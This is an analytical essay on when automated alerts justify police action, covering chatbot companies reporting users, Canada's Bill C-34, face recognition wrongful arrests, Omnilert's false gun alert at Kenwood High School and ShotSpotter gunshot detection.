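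Van Dort proposes a reporting duty modelled on the one for child abuse material. Companies would report threats flagged by their algorithms to a tipline, and independent experts would decide which ones the police should see. This would take borderline decisions away from a company with a reputation to protect, and it might spare harmless users a police visit. But if companies had to pass on everything their software flagged, the invented chatbot's company would send the tipline the private conversations of about 50,000 harmless people every quarter, along with those of 450 plotters. A duty to report only after company review would affect far fewer people, though it would leave much of the judgement with the company.

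Canada's Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot companies to have protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026). Companies would have to publish their policies and statistics about such incidents, but would not have to report the incidents to the police (Legal 500, *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)*). A new Digital Safety Commission could issue guidance on when to contact law enforcement (GALA, *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*). If the published statistics had to include referrals that came to nothing, the bill would fill the main gap in OpenAI's October announcement.

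*B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but considered it weaker than the province had wanted. A civil liberties commentary in the Epoch Times argues instead that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will push companies to monitor more conversations and hand more of them to the police. That fear is reasonable, because a company that can be fined for missing a threat but not for making a needless referral will lower its threshold for contacting the police. Much depends on regulations that do not exist yet, and Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticises the government for leaving dozens of key issues to them.

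Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the government's statement on the bill's constitutional effects, lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages. The minister responsible, Marc Miller, has defended the bill before a parliamentary committee by pointing to Tumbler Ridge, and it was still in committee on 5 December, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

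### The lawsuits and other companies

Families of victims have sued OpenAI without waiting for Parliament to act. Seven suits had already been filed when 30 more plaintiffs, including teachers and students who were at the school, sued in California on 2 September, bringing the total to 37 claims against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman (Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knew of the planned attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). According to one suit, the company's global affairs team rejected recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies the claims (One News Page's *OpenAI Sued by Tumbler Ridge Shooting Victims*, 2026).

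Altman apologised to the community in April. In September British Columbia's premier, David Eby, accused OpenAI of walking away from mediation and said the province intended to join the litigation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)). If the plaintiffs win their failure-to-warn claims, fear of damages could in practice create a duty to report that no American statute imposes. Courts would then be setting the threshold for reporting from cases in which somebody died, without hearing from the harmless users whom a lower threshold would catch.

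Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also reports some users. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a second-degree felony charge after telling Claude about her violent ideas. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) counts two voluntary reports by the company within six weeks, one about a San Francisco user who had allegedly threatened its chief executive. Brinsa found no published threshold for either report. OpenAI's phrase "imminent and credible" is vague, but users, courts and regulators can test a referral against it. The San Francisco case also shows why a published rule matters, since a company is hardly neutral when it judges a threat to its own chief executive.

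## Police face search: a lead or grounds for arrest

OpenAI's reports give the police a name and a threat, whereas a face search starts with a crime and a picture of someone the police can't identify. Officers hope the software will identify the person, but sometimes it names someone who only looks like the culprit.

### From photograph to candidate

*Facial Recognition* (2026), a policy that the New York City Police Department (NYPD) revised in February, describes how the department runs a face search for a suspect.

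1. A detective submits a probe image, meaning a picture of the unknown person, often a still from a security camera, along with the case number.
2. A trained investigator checks that the policy allows the search and that the picture is good enough. She may crop it, rotate it or adjust the brightness, but she may not alter the face.
3. The software compares the probe image with every photograph in the gallery and calculates a similarity score for each.
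4. It returns a pool of candidates, normally those with the highest scores. In many systems, a candidate must also score above a threshold.
5. The investigator compares each candidate with the probe image by eye, looking at features such as the ears, hairline, scars and tattoos.
6. Other investigators review the candidate she has chosen, and a supervisor approves or rejects the match.

If the supervisor approves, the detective receives a "possible match report". Otherwise the detective receives a negative result.

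Police forces also choose whose photographs go into the gallery. New York normally searches only arrest and parole photographs, and needs the approval of three senior officials to search others. Detroit's searches have also covered driver's licence photographs, according to the local news organisation BridgeDetroit, so they could return somebody who had never had contact with the police.

### How a stranger can rank first

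If the software lists the most similar photographs, somebody ranks first in every search, even when the culprit's photograph is not in the gallery. Setting a minimum similarity score makes an empty list possible, but a stranger's photograph is more likely to exceed that score when the gallery is large.

Suppose face recognition software scores photographs of two different people above its match threshold once in every 10 million comparisons. A search of 19 million photographs will return 1.9 strangers on average, and if the errors are independent, about 85% of searches will return at least one. With a gallery of 100,000 photographs, the same software would return a stranger in about 1% of searches. To keep the rate at 1% with 19 million photographs, it would have to make this error only once in about two billion comparisons.

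The innocent people a face search returns are those in the gallery who look most like the culprit, at least to the software, so an investigator who confirms a match by eye adds little evidence.

A larger gallery is more likely to contain the culprit, but it also contains more people who look like the culprit. Which effect matters more depends on the crime. A prolific shoplifter probably already appears in the arrest photographs. If the police have never arrested the culprit, a search of those photographs can only return no match or the wrong person. The detective usually doesn't know which kind of culprit he is looking for, so he doesn't know the base rate, which is how likely the gallery is to contain the culprit.

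### Britain's threshold dispute

British forces search the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs, according to Wilding and Boffey's investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias.

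At the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a once effective tactic now "returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed its decision the following month. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, counts 252,798 retrospective face searches (searches of stored images after an incident) in 2024. If those rates applied to all of them, the lower threshold would produce possible matches in about 142,000 searches a year and the higher one in about 35,000.

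The public learned of the problem more than a year later, in December 2025, when the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, published the results of tests on the database's software, version 5.5 of a product by the German company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), Britain's measurement institute, had measured how often a search for somebody who is not in the database returns a candidate anyway. A news report in the AI Incident Database gives the rates at one of the lower settings as 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

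These rates affect how strong a candidate is as evidence. The table's second column gives the laboratory's rates. The other two columns are calculated from them, assuming the software finds 90% of the people who are in the database and never returns more than one candidate.

| Person in the probe image | Searches that return a stranger when the person is not in the database | Candidates who are the right person, if half of those sought are in the database | Candidates who are the right person, if one in 20 is |
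|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | Over 99.9% | 99% |
| Black man | 0.4% | Over 99% | 92% |
| Asian | 4% | 96% | 54% |
| Black woman | 9.9% | 90% | 32% |

A detective should therefore trust a candidate from this software much less if the probe image shows a Black woman, especially if the culprit may have no record. The score itself would not reflect this higher risk of error.

The forces were probably right that the higher threshold made them miss real suspects. Even for Black women, at most about a tenth of test searches returned the wrong person, while the new threshold removed the results of 42% of all searches. If police searches were as accurate as the test searches, most of the lost results included the right person. But stills from security cameras may be worse than the test images. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to say which threshold forces now use.

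A low threshold is also defensible in theory if the next step is only to compare two photographs. The Home Office says trained officers review every result before anybody takes further action. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database. But nobody has counted the people whom officers questioned by mistake, and those people are more likely to be Black or Asian than they would be with fairer software. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the London police's use of face recognition, asked whether the tool is useful only if its users accept bias. Separate thresholds for each ethnic group could even out the errors, but officers would have to guess a stranger's ethnicity from a blurred still, and some groups would lose more true matches than others.

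Better software would make the choice easier. The police database was running version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when version 5.9 was available, and Cognitec told the trade publication Biometric Update that upgrades had greatly reduced the bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office decided to replace it with software by the French company Idemia for a new national service. In the laboratory's test, the Idemia software found every person who was in the database and returned no strangers for any group, across a range of thresholds (*UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*). That is a very good result, but it does not rule out errors. If a laboratory sees no errors in 1,000 searches, for example, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

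In December 2025 the Home Office planned to begin operational testing of the new system early in 2026 and expected it to go live that year. It also asked the police inspectorate and the forensic science regulator to review how police use face recognition, and began a consultation on a new legal framework. The ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias until the week before, despite regular meetings. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, concluded that forces had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards".

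### New York's "lead only" rule

Because face search matches are uncertain, NYPD policy treats a possible match as "an investigative lead only", which does not by itself justify a stop, an arrest or a search warrant. The detective must first find corroborating evidence that establishes probable cause, and every possible match report includes a notice to that effect.

The rule makes no exception for strong matches. By the calculation in the table, when a white suspect is probably in the database, the candidate would be the right person more than 99.9% of the time. If a wrongful arrest is nine times as bad as a missed one, the threshold for acting is 90%, so under a strict application of the formula the police could arrest the candidate at once.

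There are still good reasons to keep the rule. The 99.9% comes from a test, and nobody knows the error rate for a particular still from a shop camera, or the chance that the culprit is in the gallery. Corroboration is also a small burden compared with an arrest. A detective can often learn in an afternoon whether a suspect's phone was in the city that day, or whether he has the tattoo that the camera recorded. Such evidence can clear an innocent person, which another look at his face cannot do reliably.

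The policy is less clear about what counts as corroboration. It requires a second opinion from other investigators and then a supervisor's approval, much as EU law will require two people to confirm certain matches. These reviews can catch a careless comparison, but everyone looks at the same two photographs, so three approvals are much weaker evidence than three independent findings. The policy also does not require reviewers to reach their own conclusions before learning the first investigator's.

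The department also states that it has never arrested anybody solely because of a face recognition result. A police force could truthfully say this even if it arrested people on a match and one very weak piece of further evidence.

### How a suggestion becomes an identification

In 2020 someone impersonated customers of SunTrust, an American bank, and withdrew thousands of dollars from their accounts. A letter by the ACLU (2026) quotes a memo from a bank investigator to the police in Montgomery County, Maryland. He wrote that the impostor "was later identified" through an alert in which face recognition software had "suggested" Kimberlee Williams, and that comparing her arrest photographs with the bank's pictures had "resulted in the identification".

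Police arrested Williams in 2021, and she spent six months in jail before the charges were dismissed, according to The Daily Record's *‘That wasn’t me’* (2026). The memo described two steps, but the second used the same face as the first, so it added little evidence. The wording had also become more certain before any police officer read it. A "lead only" rule for detectives does not help if a bank sends them a lead that already looks like a finished identification.

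Robert Dillon's case is still in court. Dillon, 52, lives in Fort Myers, Florida. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), facial recognition software wrongly flagged him as the man who had tried to lure a child under 12 at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, hundreds of miles away on the opposite coast, and officers relied on the match instead of investigating. Dillon was the first result in the search, according to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which supplied the comparison, responded that a match alone cannot establish probable cause and that its agreement with the Jacksonville Beach police required them to send officers for training.

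If the complaint is accurate, the agency that ran the search knew the limits of the result and the officers who received it ignored them. This is a common weakness when one agency runs searches for others, because the specialists who understand a similarity score don't decide on the arrest, and the officers who do may see little more than a name and a photograph.

In *Osorio v. Kilmer*, a federal case in Kentucky, Alain Vizcay Osorio is suing Ryan Kilmer, a detective in the city of Florence, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. He accuses Kilmer of relying only on a face recognition match. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, Osorio spent time in jail on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank.

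In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to give the detective qualified immunity, which protects American officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss takes the plaintiff's account as true, so Meredith has not decided whether the detective had other evidence.

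The complaint adds that the Florence police already had a policy that treated face recognition only as a source of leads. A similar policy had failed in Detroit, as the next two cases show. An internal police rule depends on officers to follow it and supervisors to notice when they don't.

A judge reviewing a warrant application is in a better position to enforce the rule, but only if she knows about the search. Meredith found "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he arrived at Osorio's name. A Cleveland case raises the same problem. After a killing in February 2024, police sent video from a convenience store to a state intelligence centre, which searched for a man's face from the video using Clearview AI's software. The ACLU of Ohio and its allies argue in an appeal brief that officers improperly hid their reliance on this search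 when they applied for a warrant. In New York, the notice on a match report goes to the detective, and a judge sees it only if the detective passes it on.

### Why a lineup is weak corroboration

Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her in February 2023 for a carjacking she did not commit. She spent about ten hours in jail, according to Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*, and the authorities later dropped the charges. The police had run video from a petrol station through face recognition software and put an old photograph of Woodruff in a lineup, and the carjacking victim picked her.

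This appears to meet the "lead only" rule, since the software supplied a name and then the victim, who had seen the criminals, picked out the same person. But the two results are not independent. Woodruff was in the lineup because the software found that she resembled a woman in the video. If the victim remembered that woman, an innocent look-alike would also match his memory.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a witness views a lineup of six photographs. The witness picks the culprit half the time when the culprit is there, and still picks somebody half the time when the suspect is innocent. In an ordinary lineup, where an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the other five people do, the witness picks that suspect about 8% of the time. But if the software chose the suspect for a strong resemblance to the culprit, and the police chose the others to fit a general description,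 the witness might pick the innocent suspect 40% of the time.

| How the police found the suspect | Witness picks a guilty suspect | Witness picks an innocent suspect | Likelihood ratio | Probability of guilt after the pick, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without using the face | 50% | 8% | 6 | 40% |
| By a face search | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 12% |

The phrase "witness identified suspect" in a case file can refer to real evidence or to almost none. Police could improve this evidence a little by filling the lineup with other people whom the software ranked highly, so that an innocent suspect would not stand out. It would also help a little to record the witness's description before the search and compare details that the software did not use, such as height or an advanced pregnancy. ACLU lawyers point out that many wrongly arrested people differed visibly from the person in the picture.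 Michael Oliver, for example, whom Detroit police misidentified in 2019, had tattoos covering both arms.

The case against Robert Williams, also in Detroit, was even weaker. After a thief stole goods from a Shinola shop in 2018, the software returned Williams as a possible match. The police then showed six photographs to a Shinola employee, who picked Williams. But the employee had not been in the shop during the theft and had seen the thief only on the security video. The software had searched the same recording, so his choice repeated its comparison and added no eyewitness memory of the thief.

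Judge Judith Levy dismissed Woodruff's suit on 5 August 2025. She called the arrest troubling, but held that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer who prepared the warrant lacked probable cause. The officer had not known of any evidence that would have ruled Woodruff out as an accomplice. Woodruff's lawyer said he would appeal.

Levy's ruling and Meredith's are compatible, because Osorio's complaint describes a match with no further evidence, whereas Detroit police had a match and a witness. The two cases also reached the judges at different stages. But together the rulings suggest that police need very little besides a match to establish probable cause. If so, a detective needs only a lineup, and the face search makes it likely that the witness will pick the suspect. Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* reports that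 a photo lineup generally gives probable cause only together with other evidence. The match shouldn't count as that other evidence when it is also the reason police put the suspect in the lineup.

A court deciding whether an officer is personally liable also faces a narrower question than a police chief writing the rules. An officer may have acted reasonably by her department's standards even if those standards are bad, so Levy's decision is weak support for lineups as a safeguard.

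### Detroit's reforms

Detroit had a "lead only" rule well before its police arrested Woodruff. In 2019, the city's Board of Police Commissioners approved a policy that limited face searches to violent crimes and home invasions, required a supervisor to approve each match, and barred arrests based on a match alone. In Woodruff's case, the police met the last condition by holding a lineup.

In 2024 the city settled Williams's lawsuit by paying him $300,000 and agreeing to a stricter rule. The police may no longer conduct a lineup based only on a face recognition lead, and must first have independent and reliable evidence that links the suspect to the crime. The rule is right to restrict lineups, since a witness's pick looks convincing to everybody who reads the file later. Once the police have such evidence, a lineup can add to it without being the only basis for the case.

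The settlement also required an audit of every case since 2017 in which Detroit police had used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. Detroit police told BridgeDetroit in 2026 that the audit was complete, but could not immediately provide a summary of the findings. OpenAI mentioned no similar review of past cases when it loosened its criteria for reporting users.

Detroit police ran 136 face searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. Three of the nine searches in 2025 concerned murders, three aggravated assaults and two robberies. All nine were for Black men, and only one produced an investigative lead.

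The police attribute the fall to the stricter rules, which is plausible because a search is less useful to a detective who must find independent evidence before showing the candidate to a witness. But Woodruff's lawsuit had already drawn attention to the practice in 2023, before the new rules took effect in August 2024, so the settlement is probably not the only cause.

The single lead from nine searches is harder to interpret. In 2020, about 60% of 115 requests resulted in a possible match. At that rate, nine searches would produce about five matches, and the chance of getting one or none would be below 1%. Either detectives now save the software for difficult cases with poor pictures, or the police have become stricter about what they call a lead, or both. Stricter standards would be an improvement if they excluded wrong candidates, but if they excluded correct ones, some violent crimes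 in Detroit have gone unsolved as a result. The number of such cases cannot be determined from the published figures.

Victoria Camille, a member of the city's police board, wants the tool used only as a last resort. Ramis Wadood, an ACLU lawyer, praises the new policy but thinks police shouldn't run any searches, because he considers the software unreliable, particularly on people with darker skin. That argument is weaker against the best current software than against the version in Britain's database. It is still a sound objection to older products, and many police officers can't tell which kind they have.

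Detroit police can also ask the Michigan State Police to search on their behalf. They say their monthly reports include those requests. Other police forces in the state can use the same service, and Detroit's settlement does not bind them.

### The police case for face search

Police forces value face search because it can suggest a name when they have only a picture. No officer could look through 19 million custody photographs. The Michigan State Police warn that a ban would force examiners to analyse images by hand, making investigations long and costly and putting the public at greater risk. The NYPD has used the software since 2011 to investigate robberies, assaults and shootings, and also to identify the dead and people with memory loss. These last uses are easy to defend because nobody faces arrest if the match is wrong. In Britain, the Home Office reported seven times as many correct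 matches in 2022 tests after the police database received a new algorithm.

Face search therefore probably solves some crimes that would otherwise stay unsolved, but there is little evidence on how many. Detroit police have no figures on how often a search led to an arrest or a conviction. British forces ran more than half a million searches of the national database between 2018 and 2024, but the disputed figures of 56% and 14% measure possible matches, not solved cases. A possible match can be a useful lead, someone the police already suspected, or someone unconnected to the crime.

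Live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist and nearby officers respond to alerts, has better reported accuracy. POST reports that London's Metropolitan Police judged 2,067 of 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 to be correct, and that these led to 962 arrests. The ten false alerts were about one in 208 of all alerts and 0.0003% of the faces scanned.

Even that is impressive, and an officer in the street can correct a mistake quickly by checking who the person is. But mistakes can still cause harm. Shaun Thompson, a London campaigner against knife crime, says that officers detained him for 30 minutes after a false match while he proved his identity, and he is suing. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that Brian Plastow, Scotland's biometrics commissioner, objects that forces in England and Wales are "marking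 their own homework". The results are also weak evidence about searches of stored photographs, where the gallery is far larger, the picture is often poor and the suspect is not there to answer questions.

Critics also lack complete figures. The ACLU knows of at least 14 people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after relying on a false match, according to BridgeDetroit. Calculating an error rate would require the total number of searches and arrests. The count is also probably too low, because a wrongly accused person may never learn that software suggested their name. Mistakes that are discovered can take years to come to light. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in 2021, and the ACLU sent its letter about her case in April 2026.

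A police force could answer most of these questions from its own files. For each search, it would record whether the software returned a candidate, what other evidence officers found, whether that evidence came before or after any lineup, and how the case ended. It could also run searches on photographs of volunteers who it knows are not in the gallery, and count how often an investigator approves a match. That would measure the error rate of the whole procedure, including the investigators' decisions, on pictures like those its detectives submit.

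## Gun alerts from school cameras and street microphones

Police who hear that somebody at a school has a gun may have only minutes to respond, so they have a better reason to act on weak evidence than a detective with a face match, who can spend a day looking for other evidence before arresting anyone. On 20 October 2025, officers with drawn guns surrounded four teenagers outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, because software had mistaken a bag of Doritos in one boy's hand for a firearm.

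The software came from Omnilert, a Virginia company whose Gun Detect program searches footage from existing security cameras for objects that look like guns. Omnilert's staff review detections that pass a set threshold and forward some to the school district (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). The district's safety staff then validate or cancel each alert and notify the police only if they validate it. An image should therefore pass two rounds of human review before any officer responds. Principals also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes" (Baltimore County Public Schools, 2025, *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*).

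### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood

| Time | What happened | What the next person learned |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sent an alert | A camera might have recorded a gun |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police representative saw no gun and cancelled the alert | A second message announced the cancellation |
| 7:17 | The principal, who had missed the cancellation, contacted the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school | The principal had seen an alert about a gun |
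| After 7:17 | The resource officer called the local precinct, because it was after school hours | Somebody at the school might be armed |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrived | He was responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

The students describe what followed in their lawsuit, filed in November 2026. At least six police cars pulled up, and eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn. The officers made all four boys kneel, handcuffed them and searched them, according to Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*. They found no weapon. One officer told the boys as he left, "thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem".

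The district's reviewers had reached the right answer within two minutes, but Omnilert's staff had judged the image wrongly and forwarded it. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes body-camera footage of several officers studying the picture after the search and deciding that it looked more like a bag. Their opinion is weaker evidence that the mistake was obvious, because by then they knew there was no gun.

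By the time the first officer set out, the report had lost almost all the details that cast doubt on it. Someone who heard "a suspicious person with a weapon" could not tell that a program had guessed there was a weapon from a still image, that the image was at least 13 minutes old, or that three people had already rejected the alert. Some officers knew the source by the end, since one remarked, "It's the Omnilert", but it is unclear how many knew when they drew their guns.

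### Why the cancellation did not reach the officers

The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that enlarging the image on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation, according to The Banner. The principal noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to contact the safety staff and speaking with police, who had by then cleared the grounds.

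According to the complaint described in Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the footage. A screenshot doesn't change when someone cancels the alert it came from, so the recipient sees a possible gun but can't tell from the image whether a reviewer has looked at it.

Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, ten of them in the police department. A police sergeant had helped cancel it, but the responding officers had not seen the cancellation. Sending alerts to more people makes it less likely that everyone will miss a real gun, but each recipient who misses a cancellation can start a police response. If a district cancels 2,000 alerts, each sent to 15 people, and each recipient has a one in 10,000 chance of missing the cancellation and calling the police, the police will respond to about three cancelled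 alerts.

A district could hold alerts back from principals until safety staff have reviewed them. At Kenwood, that would have taken two minutes and prevented the call, but with a real gunman, a principal could use those two minutes to lock the doors. Alternatively, the district could send the alert immediately, marked as unreviewed, and show its status on the same screen as the image, so that a cancellation covers the picture. The cancellation at Kenwood was easy to miss even though it was correct and certain.

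Notifying the resource officer directly causes other problems too. In a review of a different incident, the Maryland Center for School Safety, a state agency, found that staff who did this had bypassed the 911 system, which left the first dispatch incomplete.

### What the inspector general found

The inspector general reported in November 2025 that Omnilert's monitoring had filtered out 96% of the objects that the software first flagged. Of the alerts Omnilert forwarded to the district over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. So out of every 10,000 objects the software flagged, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four required a call to the police.

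The students' lawyers describe the second figure as a false positive rate of more than 99%. Matthews points out that this goes too far, because some alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. According to the lawsuit, the software gave the Kenwood image a 90% probability of showing a firearm. Even if many alerts concerned replicas, a district where fewer than one forwarded alert in 100 needs the police should not treat that 90% as a calibrated probability.

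The reviewers' cancellation lowered the odds of a real gun much further. If 1% of forwarded alerts show a real gun, and reviewers wrongly cancel 5% of those and rightly cancel 99% of the rest, a cancelled alert has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of showing a real gun. These review rates are invented, but any competent review would bring the probability well below 1%.

The inspector general found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand as well as to the object in it. The inspector general also found no evidence of racial bias, reasoning that the program considers moving objects and not a person's race or sex. That reasoning is incomplete, because a program that never uses race as an input can still make more mistakes about some groups, as British tests of face search software showed. Ruling this out would require comparing false alert rates between groups of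 students. The boy's grandfather, Lamont Davis, doubts that the principal would have called the police if the students had been white, and examining the software cannot show whether he is right.

Investigators could not confirm that staff had received the training the district described, because the district had no attendance records to show them. They also found that the district loses control over an alert once the police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The inspector general recommended three changes:

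- The district should review how many people receive alerts.
- Staff should use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everybody sees an alert in the same format.
- School leaders and police should train together twice a year.

The district agreed to adopt the recommendations. It had already retrained its administrators and told them to take concerns to the district's safety office, and the police reminded resource officers of the after-hours procedure. Most of these remedies depend on a frightened person remembering a rule. Moving everybody to the app is more promising because it could make the cancellation harder to miss, but only if the app displays it prominently.

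The four students, represented by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, want a court to bar the district and county from using Omnilert until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff, according to the committee's *Omnilert Litigation*. Omnilert has apologised for the fear the students experienced. It called the alert a false positive but maintained that the system had responded as designed, and the superintendent also said that the program "did what it was supposed to do", according to Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*. They have a point about the first two minutes, since the program's task is to refer doubtful images to people. But a system designed to include human review also has to tell everyone who received the alert what the reviewers decided.

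### Sending officers quickly without drawn guns

The case for acting on weak evidence is strongest here, because a school shooting can kill many people within minutes and even a small chance of one justifies some response. A Baltimore County councilman said officials had shown him examples of Omnilert helping to prevent bad outcomes, but he gave no details. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, mentions a district where an AI system identified six real firearms. A school board would also need to know how many false alarms that system raised.

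Camera software also misses guns. A student wounded in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its system was running but failed to detect the handgun before the shots. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) notes that a camera cannot detect a gun that is out of its view, and that people must verify every alert because none of the systems studied is fully accurate. Four of Maryland's 24 school systems were using camera software of this kind, and six were considering it.

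A high value for *M*, the loss from missing a real gun, justifies sending somebody quickly. It does not settle what that person should do on arrival. Consider three responses, with invented losses:

| Response | Loss if there is no gun | Loss if there is a gun |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1,000 |
| Send officers to look first | 1 | 200 |
| Send officers to detain people at gunpoint | 100 | 100 |

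The loss of 100 from a needless detention at gunpoint includes the risk that a frightened teenager runs or reaches for a phone and an officer shoots him. With these losses, officers should go and look once the probability of a gun passes about 0.12%, but should detain people at gunpoint only above about 50%. A forwarded alert, with a 1% probability of a gun, therefore justifies a quick look, while a cancelled alert, at 0.05%, justifies no further action. If looking first were far more dangerous, with a loss of 600 instead of 200 when there is a gun, the threshold for detaining people at gunpoint would still be about 17%.

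A dispatcher can convey this difference in a few words. Officers could leave at once, knowing that the report was an unconfirmed camera alert, that the image was 13 minutes old and that nobody had reported shots. They could stop at a distance and watch before approaching. The long period without other calls was also evidence against the alert, since a person waving a gun outside a school would probably have prompted some. Staff with access to the camera could have checked its live picture.

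Looking first is risky, because an officer who waits may give a gunman time to fire, and one who approaches casually may be shot. It also suits an unconfirmed image much better than an emergency in which people are already hearing gunfire, when the evidence is strong and delay can be deadly. Baltimore County Police said that its officers had responded "appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". That may be fair to the officers, who were told about a weapon, but it does little to defend the procedure that gave them the information.

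Police cannot look into every alert. The district had received thousands, and officers who went to all of them would soon expect false alarms, much as nurses come to ignore sepsis alerts. It is therefore worth keeping a review step before police are sent. Police went to another county school, Parkville High, after an Omnilert alert in November 2025 and found no threat, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

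### Microphones that listen for gunfire

Many American cities have used ShotSpotter, a network of outdoor microphones sold by a company now called SoundThinking. When several microphones pick up a loud bang, software calculates where it came from using the differences in when the sound reached each one. A company reviewer listens to the recording and, if it sounds like gunfire, sends the location to the police, usually within about a minute. The alert gives officers a place to search but no description of who fired.

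In August 2021 Chicago's Office of Inspector General examined 50,176 alerts that ShotSpotter had classified as probable gunshots between January 2020 and May 2021. Police records showed evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. The share was 10.9% when alerts with no record of the police response were excluded.

The company correctly replied that an alert without evidence is not necessarily a false alarm. A shooter can pick up the cartridge cases or use a revolver, which does not eject them, and officers searching in the dark can miss evidence. The company has claimed 97% accuracy, but that figure counts an alert as right unless a police customer reports a mistake, and officers who find nothing usually cannot tell whether the alert was mistaken. The true share of alerts caused by gunfire could lie almost anywhere between the share for which police found evidence and 97%.

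New York City's comptroller published similar results in June 2024. Of 940 alerts in June 2023, police confirmed a shooting after 122 (13%), judged 47 unfounded and could neither confirm nor rule out a shooting in the other 771. The police could reduce this uncertainty by firing test shots at known places and times to measure missed gunfire, and by setting off fireworks to measure false alarms.

Research on whether the microphones reduce violence is discouraging. Criminologists who studied Chicago and Kansas City found that police collected more ballistic evidence in areas with the microphones, but they did not find that shootings fell. Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in September 2024. Supporters can still argue that the alerts help officers reach wounded people whom nobody has reported, even when police don't catch the shooter.

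### Stopping people near an alert

Even a correct gunshot alert is weak evidence against any particular person nearby. Suppose that gunfire causes 90% of alerts, that the shooter is still in the street when police arrive in 30% of those cases, and that officers usually find five people there. Each of those people then has about a 5% chance of being the shooter.

US courts have looked for more than the alert when deciding whether officers had reasonable suspicion for a stop. In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), police in Peoria, Illinois, stopped a car driving away from the area of two ShotSpotter alerts and found a handgun. The Seventh Circuit appeals court upheld the stop two to one. The majority relied on the danger of the crime, the short time and distance from the shots, the light traffic and the officer's experience of the area, and it doubted that a single alert would be enough. Chief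 Judge Diane Wood dissented, objecting to stopping a car simply because it came from the place where shots were reported.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a stop in *State v. Nimmer* (2022) on stronger facts. Milwaukee officers arrived about a minute after an alert and found one man there, who sped up and turned one side of his body away from them. Finding only one person at the scene raises the probability that he is the shooter. His movements are weaker corroboration, because people who are merely afraid of the police also hurry away.

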